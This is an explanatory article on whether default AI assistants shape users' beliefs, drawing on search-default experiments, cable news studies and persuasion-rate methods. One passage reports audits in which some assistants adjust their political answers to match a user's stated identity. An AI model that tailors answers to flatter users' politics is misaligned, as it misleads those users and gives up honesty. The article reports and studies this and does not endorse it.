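# Do default AI assistants change what people believe? Evidence from media monopolies and chatbot experiments

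## What would it mean for a default assistant to change beliefs?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot or Grok, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Many people never choose one. Instead, a phone maker puts an assistant on the device before sale (preinstallation), or a software company adds one to a messaging app or office program that people already use (bundling). That assistant becomes the default, the option a person gets without choosing. People ask assistants about vaccines, taxes and elections, so whoever sets the default may have some influence over what people believe, whom they trust and what they ask. Nobody appears to have assigned a commercial default at random and then measured beliefs, so most of the relevant evidence comes from studies of newspapers and television and from experiments with chatbots.

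Suppose Nadia and Tom buy phones in the same week and start with the same opinion of nuclear power. Nadia's phone comes with assistant A as the default, and Tom's comes with assistant B. For the phones to make their opinions differ a year later, four things have to happen. The default has to change which assistant they use, the assistant has to give them answers that bear on nuclear power, those answers have to change what they think, and the change has to last until someone measures it. If any of these steps fails completely, the default has no effect on their opinions.

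### From the phone to the opinion

Nadia might ignore A or quickly install B. She might also have picked A anyway, in which case the default didn't cause her to use it. Researchers have measured this effect for search engines by changing people's default. Assistants complicate the measurement because many people multihome, meaning they regularly use more than one. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users and found that four in five had tried a second assistant, though only about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks.

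Use alone is not enough, because Nadia may spend the year asking A only for recipes. Little is known about how often people bring politics to their assistants. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI providers' usage reports do not estimate how much of the content is political. It describes political use as often involving looking things up or working on documents, more than voicing opinions.

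A's answer also has to differ from the one B would have given, and sometimes it does. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six chatbots on issues in the 2026 Swedish election. Given neutral prompts, GPT usually produced balanced or ambivalent text, while Grok and DeepSeek more often produced text that only supported the proposition. An assistant's slant is its consistent lean in what it selects, stresses or leaves out. It is harder to determine than a newspaper's because the assistant's answers can depend on who is asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. On contentious topics, Claude refused most of them but engaged more with conservatives, without shifting its answers towards their views. Grok shifted its answers towards conservatives' views and gave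 liberals centrist answers. The newer Grok 4.3 also leaned more conservative than Grok 3. So two people with the same default assistant can read different answers, and an update can change what both of them read even if the default stays the same.

People's reading can change without a detectable change in their opinions. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) randomly offered American Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets, and about half of those with an offer subscribed to at least one. Posts from the outlets appeared in their feeds, and they visited the outlets' websites, even when the outlet did not match their politics. The news sites that the two groups visited differed in slant by 14% of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives. About two months later, Levy found no detectable effect on their political opinions.

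Changes in opinion may fade. Much of what researchers know about this comes from survey experiments, in which they randomly assign participants a message or conversation and then ask questions about it. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes one in which presenting a bill in terms of special interests raised support by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Ten days later the effect was 0.41. Only about half the participants answered the follow-up, so the later estimate is too imprecise to rule out either that the effect had disappeared or that it had not faded at all. Unlike someone who receives a single message, Nadia can keep asking her default assistant questions. Each new answer might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, but a one-off experiment can't show whether it does.

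### Why comparing users proves nothing

Comparing the beliefs of people who use A with those of people who use B can't show on its own whether the assistants changed those beliefs, because people choose sources that suit them and the two groups already differed. In Zou's survey, people whose main assistant was Claude were 33 years old on average, against 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini, and the share earning over $100,000 was 20 percentage points higher among Claude's users than among Gemini's. The problem is worse for television. In Niskanen Center's *How Fox News Channel Spreads its Message and Persuades Viewers* (2017), the political scientist Gregory Martin notes that the share of Republicans in Fox's audience is roughly twice that in CNN's. Much of that difference comes from conservatives choosing Fox.

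Comparing users with non-users does not by itself show that an assistant changed anyone's beliefs. Zou, who works at the firm Profound, reports that 76% of Claude's users rank it among their three most trusted platforms, against 41% of people who know of it but do not use it. She concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it. She may be right, but the same gap would appear if people who already trusted Claude were more likely to start using it, and a single survey is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Adjusting for age and income does not remove differences that the survey didn't measure.

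Selection can make an effect look smaller as well as larger, so the naive comparison is not always an upper limit. Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) gives the example of schooling and pay. Among American men born in the 1930s, each extra year of education went with about 7% higher earnings. The economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger then used the fact that children born early in the year could leave school sooner than those born later. Since birthdays are a matter of chance, this rule changed how long some people stayed in school for reasons unrelated to their talent or ambition. Angrist and Krueger estimated that an extra year of school raised earnings by 9%, more than the raw association.

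School-leaving rules of this kind are a natural experiment, an event or rule that exposes some people to something for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study (here their earnings, elsewhere their political views). Random assignment by a researcher achieves the same thing more cleanly. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used the channel number that local cable systems happened to give Fox News as a natural experiment. A default assistant could also be one if chance, rather than the buyer's taste, decided which assistant came with the phone.

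### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment with invented numbers, 20,000 people buy phones. A random draw gives half of them assistant A as the default and the other half assistant B, and everyone can switch. A year later, researchers survey them on which assistants they use and whether they agree that nuclear power is safe.

| | A as default | B as default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
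| Use A regularly | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Agree that nuclear power is safe | 52% | 50% | 2 points |

The 40 points are the first stage, which is how much the assignment changed actual use. The 2 points are the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned A, whether or not a person ever opened it. A regulator who wants to know how a preinstallation deal affected the population needs the intent-to-treat effect.

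The effect of A on people who used it only because it was the default is a separate question. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a methods guide, sorts people by how they respond to an assignment. In the B group, 30% of buyers used A anyway, so 30% would use A whichever assistant came with the phone. In the A group, 30% did not use A, so another 30% would not use it in either case. The remaining 40% are compliers, who use A only if it is the default. If the default changed only the compliers' behaviour, they alone produced the 2-point gap, and the effect on them, called the complier effect, is 2 divided by 0.40, or 5 points. This effect still combines several steps. For example, 5 points could mean that one complier in ten asked about nuclear power and half of those changed their minds.

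The division depends on two assumptions. The first is that nobody uses A only when the phone comes with B. The second is that the assignment affects beliefs only through the use of A, which could easily fail with assistants. For example, a buyer might use B if it came with the phone, but use no assistant at all if the phone came with A. The assignment would then change what this person reads even though they never use A. The same problem would arise if the phones also came with different news apps.

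Dividing by the first stage also widens the confidence interval. With 10,000 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 points for the intent-to-treat effect and from about 1.5 to 8.5 points for the complier effect. A weak default would make the complier interval much wider.

The same arithmetic applies to Levy's Facebook experiment, which compared people offered subscriptions to outlets opposed to their politics with people offered subscriptions to outlets that shared them. Hostility towards the other party was 0.03 standard deviations lower in the group offered opposing outlets. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how spread out answers are, which allows comparisons across different scales.) Since roughly half took up the offer, the effect on those who subscribed because of it was about twice as large, 0.06 SD.

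### The persuasion rate

A 5-point effect means one thing if half the public already agreed and another if nine in ten did, because in the second case hardly anyone was left to convince. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, use a measure that allows for this, the persuasion rate. It estimates the share of people who change their behaviour because of a message, among those whom it reached and had not already convinced:

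$$f = \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

Here $T$ is the treatment group, $C$ is the control group, $y$ is the share of a group who act as the message urges, and $e$ is the share the message reached. $y_0$ is the share who would have acted that way without the message. The first fraction is the intent-to-treat effect divided by the first stage. The second scales the result up to account for people who needed no persuading.

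A study of door-to-door canvassing in New Haven in 1998 illustrates the calculation. Turnout was 47.2% among households the campaign set out to visit and 44.8% among the rest, a difference of 2.4 percentage points. Canvassers reached only 27.9% of the households on their list, so the effect on those they reached was 2.4 divided by 0.279, or 8.6 points. Researchers cannot observe $y_0$, the turnout without canvassing, so they usually substitute the control group's turnout. Here that means 55.2% of people would not have voted otherwise. Dividing 8.6% by 0.552 gives a persuasion rate of 15.6%.

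Persuasion rates can make very different results easier to compare. DellaVigna and Gentzkow list three studies in which partisan news changed vote shares by 0.4, 2.2 and 11.2 percentage points. The persuasion rates were closer together, at 11.6%, 10.2% and 20%, because they account for how many people the news reached, which differed greatly between the studies.

Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, show that $f$ can also mislead. It is in general not the persuasion rate of any actual group of people, because the compliers may have started with different views from everyone else. In an experiment with free *Washington Post* subscriptions, the offer raised regular newspaper reading by only about 6 points, from 50% to 56%, and voting for the Democratic candidate by 5 points. The formula then gives a persuasion rate of 110%, which is impossible. For the New Haven canvassers,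 Jun and Lee calculate that the data establish only that the rate was at least 4.3% in the whole population and at least 8.6% among compliers. A figure like 15.6% is best used to compare studies.

In the phone example, the persuasion rate is just under 10% if A consistently argues that nuclear power is safe. A canvasser wants people to vote, but an assistant that gives balanced answers doesn't argue for either side, and one that adapts to the user may argue for opposite sides with different people. Effects in opposite directions could cancel out, leaving an average rate near zero even though many people had changed their minds.

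### Which beliefs, and compared with what

"Changing beliefs" covers at least three outcomes that studies often mix. The first is beliefs about facts, which a person can get right or wrong, such as how many people a reactor accident killed. The second is political attitudes and votes, which concern what a person favours. The third is habits of trust and inquiry, which are less visible. They include which sources a person trusts, whether they check an answer, and what they think to ask.

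These can change separately, as an experiment with an older kind of default showed. In *The consequences of online partisan media* (2021), Guess, Barberá and colleagues paid participants to change their browser settings and the accounts they followed on social media during the 2018 American midterm campaign, so that they would see more news from either Fox News or the left-leaning HuffPost. According to Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021), those with Fox as their homepage viewed nearly four more of its pages a day, and those with HuffPost about one more. Knowledge of recent events improved for a while, but opinions and votes did not measurably change. Trust in the mainstream media fell in both groups and was still lower up to a year later, an effect the experiment would have missed if it had measured only votes.

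The answer also depends on what the default replaces. The phone example compares one assistant with another, so it misses any effect they share. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) had 7,434 people rate answers from leading models. On average, liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok, though the lean varied by issue. If A and B lean the same way and persuade equally well, Nadia and Tom will still agree with each other after a year, but both may have changed their beliefs. Only a comparison with people who have no assistant would reveal that change.

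Such people are common. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that about half of American adults now use AI chatbots, roughly a quarter of them every day.

Daily users are a quarter of all adults, or about half of everyone who uses a chatbot. A default assistant could affect them quite differently from adults who don't use chatbots. Without the assistant that came with a new phone, daily users would mainly use another assistant, while non-users would turn to a search engine, a newspaper or a well-informed friend.

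## Does making an assistant the default get people to use it?

A default assistant can change what people believe only if making it the default changes which assistant they use. The closest evidence comes from search engines. Economists paid people to change their default search engine and then tracked their searches for two months. Many kept using the new engine, even though almost nobody chose it when simply asked to pick one. Defaults may work differently for assistants, because most people who use one have already tried its biggest rival.

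### What phones and computers come with

Google's assistant, Gemini, is the usual default on Android phones. Google set September 4, 2026 as the date it would start removing the older Google Assistant, according to Android Authority's *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant* (2026). Once the change reaches a phone, saying "Hey Google" or holding the power button opens Gemini, and the owner can't switch back to Google Assistant.

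Android owners can still install ChatGPT or Claude, but these assistants can do less on the phone than Gemini can. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, several Android functions are almost exclusively available to Gemini, including starting the assistant by voice and carrying out tasks inside other apps. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android phones. The Commission has ordered Google to give rivals equal access, mostly by August 2027, and Google is contesting the order in court, as Sood reports in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (2026). Phone makers can still preinstall other apps and set their own defaults.

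On September 14, 2026, Apple released new iPhone software whose default assistant is Siri AI, an overhaul of its older assistant. Apple used Google's Gemini models in training it, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). The defaults on the two main kinds of phone are therefore related, and their answers may be more alike than the brand names suggest. ChatGPT is a secondary option on the iPhone. *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026) described a test version of the app that started with Siri but let users switch quickly to ChatGPT. Apple says on its *macOS 27* page that it could not ship Siri AI in the EU with the new iPhone and iPad software, and blames EU competition law.

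Microsoft began adding its assistant, Copilot, to Windows in 2023, and Meta has since put Meta AI into WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger. Some people also get AI answers by default from their search engine, without opening an assistant. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) examined a month of browsing records from 900 people in 2025 and found that about 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary written by Google's AI.

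### An experiment with search engines

For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited American adults who searched with Google or Bing on a desktop or laptop in spring 2024. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The results cover the 1,461 who kept the extension to the end and met the other conditions, such as having one clear main search engine. Google was the main search engine for 96% of them.

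The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups:

| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change browser bookmarks | 1% |
| Active Choice | Made people choose a default, then helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Switch Bonus | Offered money to use Bing for 14 days, then made people choose | 22% |
| Default Change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | 40% |

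Making people choose a search engine had almost no effect. Only 1.2% of Google users in the Active Choice group chose Bing. Yet in the first survey, 56% of Google users had said they used Google partly because it was their browser's default. People can use a search engine because it is the default and still pick it when they have to choose.

In the Default Change group, 81% accepted the $10, made Bing their default and agreed to do at least 90% of their searches there for two days. They then received no further payment or instructions about which engine to use. Among those who switched, Bing's share of searches fell from 100% to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. They knew how to switch back because the researchers had walked them through the settings page.

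Including people who turned the money down, the group offered payment ended up making about 40% of its searches on Bing, compared with 1% in the control group. The first stage is therefore 39 points, close to the invented 40 points in the example of Nadia and Tom. This estimate is rough because the group had only 136 people, so the 46% among those who switched could easily be ten points too high or too low. The payment also made people try Bing properly for two days, whereas someone who buys a new phone can ignore its assistant from the start.

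### Why people stayed with Bing

Allcott and colleagues designed the groups to separate three reasons people might stay with a default. The first is switching costs, the time and trouble of changing it. The second is inattention, which means people never get round to considering a change, even when they would prefer one. The third is mistaken beliefs about quality, which lead people to avoid a rival because they think it is worse than it is.

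People in the Active Choice group chose Google even though they had to consider the question and had help with the settings, so neither inattention nor the effort of switching explains their choice. People in the Switch Bonus group faced the same choice, but those who took the money had first used Bing for two weeks. Bing's final share was about 20 percentage points higher in this group than in the Active Choice group, and the researchers attribute the difference to experience with Bing. The Default Change group also gained experience with Bing but did not have to choose again afterwards. Bing's share in that group was another 18 points higher, which suggests inattention. This last comparison is only approximate, because more people accepted the Default Change group's two-day offer than the Switch Bonus group's two-week offer.

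The payments showed that many people had only a weak preference for their search engine. Bing's share of searches was 31% when people were offered $1 to use it for two weeks, 64% when they were offered $10, and 74% when they were offered $25. After two weeks with Bing, people who had taken the $10 still rated Google higher on average, but the gap had shrunk by about a third.

The reasons people gave fit this account. Among those in the Switch Bonus group who kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it (they could give both reasons). In the Default Change group, 38% of those who kept Bing said they wanted to, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

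Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model of how people choose search engines to these results. They estimated that switching costs are worth less than a cent per fortnight and that 34% of people never pay attention to the choice. The typical Chrome user would want $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after trying it. So many people are nearly indifferent between the two that this 21-cent drop changes which one a lot of them choose.

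The researchers used the model to simulate the American desktop market, where Google's share is 89%. Making everyone choose a search engine leaves that share almost unchanged, because the few people who leave Google are offset by Bing users who switch to it. Correcting people's beliefs about quality, without making anyone choose, lowers it to 80%. Doing both lowers it to 76%. The researchers conclude that being the default protects Google mainly by keeping people from trying Bing, so people continue to underrate Bing and would pick Google even if asked to choose.

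That conclusion is about a default most people already like. The balance changes when the default is something they would not have chosen. In the model, 18% of Chrome users would choose Bing if they had tried it and paid attention. If Bing became Chrome's default, its share there would be the people who never pay attention plus the attentive people who like it:

$$0.34 + (1 - 0.34) \times 0.18 \approx 0.46$$

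So Bing would have 46% of Chrome users, although only 18% would prefer it. The other 28% would rather use Google but never get round to switching back, which is why the researchers estimate that making Bing the default in every browser would cost users the equivalent of $73 each per year. Inattention would account for most of Bing's gain, though it contributes little to Google's lead.

Someone who would have picked Gemini as their assistant anyway is like a Google user on Chrome, which already defaults to Google. If Nadia prefers ChatGPT but her power button opens Gemini, she is more like a Google user whose browser has switched to Bing. The default affects her mainly if she doesn't bother to change her habits.

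Another part of the experiment tested whether people leave when a search engine gets worse. For half of the Google users offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, the extension secretly reversed the order of results on each Bing page, putting the least relevant first. These users rated Bing lower than the other half did, but Bing's share of their searches afterwards was only 3.4 percentage points lower. That difference could be due to chance, although the data can't rule out a drop of up to 9 points. If people are slow to leave a search engine with visibly worse results, they may also be slow to leave an assistant whose answers have become slanted, which is harder to notice. This is only a guess, because the experiment didn't test whether people detect slant.

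### Does it help to make people choose?

A choice screen asks people to pick a search engine instead of giving them a default. Allcott and colleagues' simulation suggests that adding a choice screen to Chrome would reduce Google's share by 1.3 percentage points. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) estimates that real choice screens in the European Economic Area (the EU and a few neighbours) reduced Google's share by less than one percentage point, while interventions in Russia and Turkey reduced it by more than ten.

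The first European choice screens were a weak test of what happens when a default disappears, because the preinstalled apps stayed in place. Decarolis and colleagues describe how, from April 2019, Android users who opened Google's app store after an update could add apps from a list of five search engines and another of five browsers. Russia also used a choice screen, so the format alone doesn't explain why the results differed. Many Russians already knew Yandex, a strong domestic search engine. If people don't choose rivals because they don't know them, a choice screen should work better where the rival is familiar.

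Allcott and colleagues also simulated a delayed choice screen. Every browser would start with Bing, and Chrome users would have to choose a search engine after two weeks. In the simulation, Google's share falls by 15 points and users are on average about as well off as before. People get to know Bing, and those who still prefer Google can choose it. The result assumes that two weeks is long enough to judge a search engine and that people set up a new browser only every six years. British proposals for yearly search choice screens could extend repeated choice to assistants, since qualifying assistants could appear on the screens, according to Reuters' *Google Faces UK Push To Put AI Assistants on Android* (2026).

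### How far this applies to assistants

Preinstallation has clearly not decided which assistant Americans use most. In June 2026, Zou's survey asked people which assistants they had used in the past month and which they relied on for most of their tasks:

| Assistant | Used in past month | Main assistant | Main assistant, as a share of its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% | 33% |
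| Copilot | 35% | 4% | 12% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | 21% |
| Meta AI | 21% | 0.6% | 3% |
| Grok | 20% | 2% | 9% |

Zou's employer, Profound, has a commercial interest in this market because it sells companies tools for tracking how AI assistants present their brands. The sample came from a panel of people who take online surveys for money. It included only people who had used an assistant in the past month, so it can't show how many people never use the one on their phone. The survey also came before Siri AI and before the date Google set for removing its older assistant, so its figures don't reflect the effects of those changes.

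Copilot and Meta AI are the clearest cases of wide distribution without much reliance. About as many people had used Copilot as Claude, but more of them used Claude as their main assistant, even though it isn't built into phones or computers to a comparable degree. A fifth of these users had used Meta AI, but almost none made it their main assistant. Copilot does better at work. Employers or schools provide 72% of its paid plans, and its share of work tasks is roughly double its share of personal ones. A default can apparently get people to use an assistant in one part of their lives, but an assistant that only summarises meetings may not affect their political beliefs much.

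Gemini looks more like a successful default. A quarter of users rely on it most, and they are the least likely to give different tasks to different assistants. 38% do so, compared with 43% of all users and 51% of those who mainly use Claude. Zou suggests that Gemini serves as "a settled default". People who mainly use Gemini also gave switching costs the lowest rating as a reason for their choice, at 2.9 out of 5. This resembles the search experiment, in which people stayed with Bing although leaving was easy.

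The five-point difference from the average may have more ordinary explanations. About 500 people in the survey mainly used Gemini, so the difference is not much larger than sampling error. They were also older than the users of ChatGPT or Claude, and older people use assistants less for coding and work. Someone who only looks things up has little reason to keep a second assistant. Zou doesn't report which phones people had, so we can't tell from her figures whether Gemini's users chose it or used it because it was already on their phones.

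ChatGPT's lead doesn't show that defaults are weak, either. Suppose 40% of the people surveyed had Android phones, and the Gemini default made 39% of them adopt it as their main assistant, as large an effect as in the search experiment. The default would then account for about 16 of Gemini's 25 percentage points, and ChatGPT could still be well ahead. The same table could also result if the default had no effect and a quarter of users liked Gemini best.

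In the survey, at least 63% of users must have used both ChatGPT and Gemini in the past month, because the two shares add up to 163%. So at least four in five Gemini users had also used ChatGPT. People's lack of experience with Bing protected Google in search. A default assistant can't get much of that protection against ChatGPT, but it could against Claude, which two-thirds of users had not used in the past month. Inattention could keep anyone on the default, but its effect may be weaker when a person already has two assistants on the phone and chooses between them several times a day.

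Participants in the search experiment, by contrast, rarely used more than one search engine. Allcott and colleagues had excluded people without a consistent main search engine, and the remaining Google users did 98% of their searches on Google. For them, changing the default meant replacing almost all the search results they read. For someone who uses two assistants, it might move only a few questions a day from one to the other. The default would then affect which assistant the person uses but have a smaller effect on what they read.

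Using several assistants is even more common among enthusiasts. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed people recruited largely through technology forums, and 82% of the 170 who gave complete answers used two or more. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. The researchers see this as a sign of habit and default effects. An equally plausible explanation is that people who have already left one assistant are harder to please. If habit and defaults do explain the gap, the assistant that comes with a person's first phone could keep an advantage long after that phone is replaced.

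People may also keep the default settings inside an assistant. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) describes a survey of 116 people who had used both ChatGPT and a chatbot provided by their university. They used ChatGPT more often, even though the university provided the other chatbot. The university chatbot let them choose between AI models, and 78% knew this, but only 41% had ever changed the default model. The default model could matter as much as the default app for what people believe, because the model writes the answers.

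Even when a default increases use, the new use may not replace other sources. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found that when more households got access to ChatGPT's search function, they used ChatGPT more, but their use of ordinary search engines did not detectably fall overall. Households that had previously searched little cut back on ordinary search, while the others seem to have added ChatGPT to what they already did. A default assistant might likewise become one more source for heavy internet users and a replacement for people who look things up less often, which would give it more influence over the second group.

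Nobody appears to have repeated the search experiment with assistants. The closest work in progress is another search experiment, this time on phones. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes a small program that changes the default search engine on participants' iPhones. One group gets DuckDuckGo as the new default, and other groups choose from a list, sometimes with Google last or missing. The paper did not yet include results. Until someone runs a similar experiment with assistants, 39 points is better treated as a high estimate than a typical one. It comes from people who had one search engine and were paid to try another, while most assistant users already have a second assistant to go back to.

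## What did a better channel position do for cable news?

Research on cable television measured how people voted, while the search engine experiment measured only what they used. By 2002 the vast majority of American cable subscribers could watch all three main cable news channels, CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Fox News leans conservative, and MSNBC moved left from about 2006. The channel numbers differed from place to place. If Nadia's cable company put Fox News at 25 and Tom's put it at 65, Nadia would come across it sooner when flicking through the channels, though Tom could still watch it whenever he liked. Channel numbers are probably the closest parallel in media research to a default assistant, whose alternatives also stay available but take more effort to reach.

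### When Fox News came to town

An earlier study, *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007), made a cruder comparison, between towns whose cable company carried Fox News and towns whose company did not. It covered 9,256 towns in 28 states. Fox News launched a month before the 1996 presidential election, and by the 2000 election about 20% of these towns had it. Most towns had a single cable company with limited channel space, so when Fox News arrived depended heavily on when that company struck a deal. AT&T, which had bought a company that signed early, offered Fox News in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5%.

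DellaVigna and Kaplan found that between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose more in towns with Fox than in towns without it, by 0.4 percentage points when they compared towns in the same congressional district and by 0.7 points when they compared towns in the same county. Both estimates adjust for demographics and the size of the cable system, because the towns with Fox were larger and more urban, and their cable systems carried far more channels. In a simple comparison of all the towns, the Republican share rose less in towns with Fox (5.9 points) than in towns without it (7.1 points).

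About a third of people lived in towns where cable carried Fox, so the effect on the national vote was smaller, at 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes. The same calculation gives roughly 10,800 votes in Florida, where George W. Bush won the presidency by winning the state by 537 votes.

Fox also raised the Republican share in that year's Senate elections by about 0.7 points, although it hardly covered most of those races. In the two months before the vote, two of its main evening shows mentioned the two candidates in New York 99 times and all other Senate candidates combined 73 times. DellaVigna and Kaplan conclude that Fox moved its viewers' general political leanings, not just their opinions of the people it covered. If assistants work the same way, slanted answers about one subject could affect what people think about others.

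The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, by about 0.2 points for every ten extra channels in the district comparison. Other channels may have balanced what Fox reported, or fewer people may simply have watched Fox when they had more alternatives.

### Why the persuasion rate runs from 3% to 28%

The persuasion rate adjusts for how many people a message reached, so calculating it requires deciding who counts as a viewer. DellaVigna and Kaplan had two measures. The recall audience is everyone who said they had watched a channel in the past seven days, which was 17% of people for Fox. The diary audience is everyone whose week-long viewing diary included at least one full half-hour of the channel, which was only 3.5% for Fox.

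Cable access to Fox raised the diary audience by 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points. DellaVigna and Kaplan could not estimate the increase in the recall audience directly, so they multiplied the diary figures by 3.4, the ratio of CNN's recall audience to its diary audience.

| Towns compared within the same | Effect on Republican share | Extra viewers (recall) | Persuasion rate (recall) | Extra viewers (diary) | Persuasion rate (diary) |
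|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District | 0.42 points | 12.7 points | 3.4% | 3.7 points | 11.6% |
| County | 0.69 points | 8.6 points | 8.3% | 2.5 points | 28.3% |

Each row uses the same votes but defines a viewer differently. The diary measure leaves out people who watched for twenty minutes at a time. If Fox persuaded some of them, the calculation attributes their votes to the heavier viewers and makes Fox look more persuasive than it was. The recall measure has the opposite problem because it counts people who saw almost nothing or who misremembered. The 11.6% in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's comparison of studies is a diary figure. The abstract of an earlier working paper by DellaVigna and Kaplan gave only a range of 3% to 8%, and their later chapter *The Political Impact of Media Bias* uses 4% to 8% as its baseline.

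Anyone who calculates a persuasion rate for an assistant will also have to choose whom to count as exposed. In Zou's survey, about three times as many people had recently used Gemini as relied on it most, so this choice could change the rate by a factor of three.

### The data were out of date

DellaVigna and Kaplan took their cable system data from an annual industry directory. Martin and Yurukoglu later found that its publishers had updated only 22% of the entries between 1999 and 2000, while Fox was spreading quickly. About 40% of the towns that DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as having no Fox News on cable did have it, and about 25% had had it since 1998. Martin and Yurukoglu also checked old television listings in local newspapers for 45 places where the directory disagreed with data from Nielsen, the audience measurement company, and found that Nielsen's data were correct for 42 of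 them.

With Nielsen's data, the estimate falls from 0.42 to 0.36 points within districts and from 0.69 to 0.26 points within counties. This is surprising, because mixing up the two groups of towns would normally make an effect look smaller. Martin and Yurukoglu suggest that the towns listed in the old directory had had Fox for longer, giving its influence more time to build up, but they lacked the data to check.

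The corrected data also weaken one of the original study's best checks. Fox could not have affected how votes changed between 1992 and 1996, so towns that later got it should look no different from other towns over those years. In the original data, they did not become more Republican. In the corrected data, comparing towns within districts gives a "Fox effect" of 0.28 points for 1992 to 1996, not far below the 0.36 points for the period when Fox was on the air. The 0.28 could easily be chance, but it makes the 0.36 harder to trust. When towns are compared within counties, this false effect almost disappears, but the estimate for the period when Fox was on the air is 0.26 points, which is only just distinguishable from zero.

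DellaVigna and Kaplan found no effect in their first draft, which gave a village the same weight as a city, included several hundred towns with unreliable records and covered four fewer states. They had good reasons to change these things, since a village's vote is weaker evidence about the average voter. But an effect that depends on such choices is not robust. Fox probably helped Republicans in 2000, by roughly 0.3 points where cable carried it, and the persuasion rates in the table are best read as rough guides.

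### From channel numbers to minutes

Once nearly every cable system carried Fox, researchers could no longer compare places with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu used Fox's channel number instead. Broadcast stations usually had the lowest numbers, followed by the oldest cable channels, and cable companies often gave a new channel the next free slot. Fox's number in a given town therefore depended on when the local company upgraded its equipment and the order in which it finished negotiating with new channels. Companies then avoided moving channels because that could confuse customers, so a number Fox got by chance in the 1990s could last for a decade. On average, Fox was about the 40th channel in the line-up, with a standard deviation of about 17 places.

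A channel's number matters because viewers are probably on one of the popular low-numbered channels when a programme ends, and they tend to stop early as they move through the line-up looking for something else. Martin and Yurukoglu checked 34 cable channels in similar positions, including some unrelated to news, and found that viewing fell steadily as the number rose.

The first-stage estimates use Nielsen's viewing figures for 2005 to 2008. Each one-place increase in Fox's channel position reduced its viewing by about 0.17 minutes per household per week. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that a position one standard deviation better raised viewing by about 2.5 minutes a week, or about 6% of the 43-minute average. Being on the cable system at all added about 22 minutes. A better channel position therefore had a much weaker effect than the default in the search experiment, which moved 39% of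 searches to another engine.

The 2.5 minutes is an average over all households, including those with satellite television, whose channel numbers did not depend on the local cable line-up. Since many people watch no cable news, the average probably reflects a few people who watched much more Fox and many whose viewing didn't change.

### From minutes to votes

Martin and Yurukoglu then compared the 2008 presidential vote in thousands of zip codes where Fox had different channel numbers. They adjusted for many local characteristics, including income, religion and how the county had voted in 1996. An extra 2.5 minutes of Fox a week raised the Republican share by 0.3 percentage points among people whose viewing depended on the channel number, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.6 points.

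Suppose Fox is on channel 25 in Nadia's town and channel 65 in Tom's. If each place in the line-up matters equally, people in Nadia's town would watch about 7 more minutes of Fox a week than people in Tom's, and the Republican share would be about one point higher. Martin and Yurukoglu also give their result as 7.2 points for each extra hour a week, but that is an extrapolation, because no plausible change of channel number would raise average viewing by an hour.

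The main estimate is less certain than it appears. When Martin and Yurukoglu compared zip codes only with others in the same county, as the stricter version of the earlier study did, the effect of 2.5 minutes of viewing was about 0.25 points, with an interval from about −0.3 to 1.1. Cable systems within a county did not differ enough to give a clear answer. Survey data on individual voters gave a higher estimate with an even wider interval. The 2004 and 2012 elections offer some support for the main estimate, since lower channel numbers also went with more Republican votes in those years, by similar amounts. For MSNBC, which had a much smaller audience, they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

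Martin and Yurukoglu's estimate from channel numbers was about ten times as large as the association they would have found by simply comparing places that watched more Fox with places that watched less. The simple comparison would have understated the effect, whereas the usual worry is that selection inflates it. Part of the reason is that Nielsen measured viewing in many zip codes from a handful of households, and the resulting noise weakens the association. Martin and Yurukoglu also suspect that a channel number mostly affects people without strong loyalties, who are easier to persuade. The same may not hold for default assistants, because someone can be indifferent between two apps and still have firm political opinions.

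### Did the numbers matter only because of viewing?

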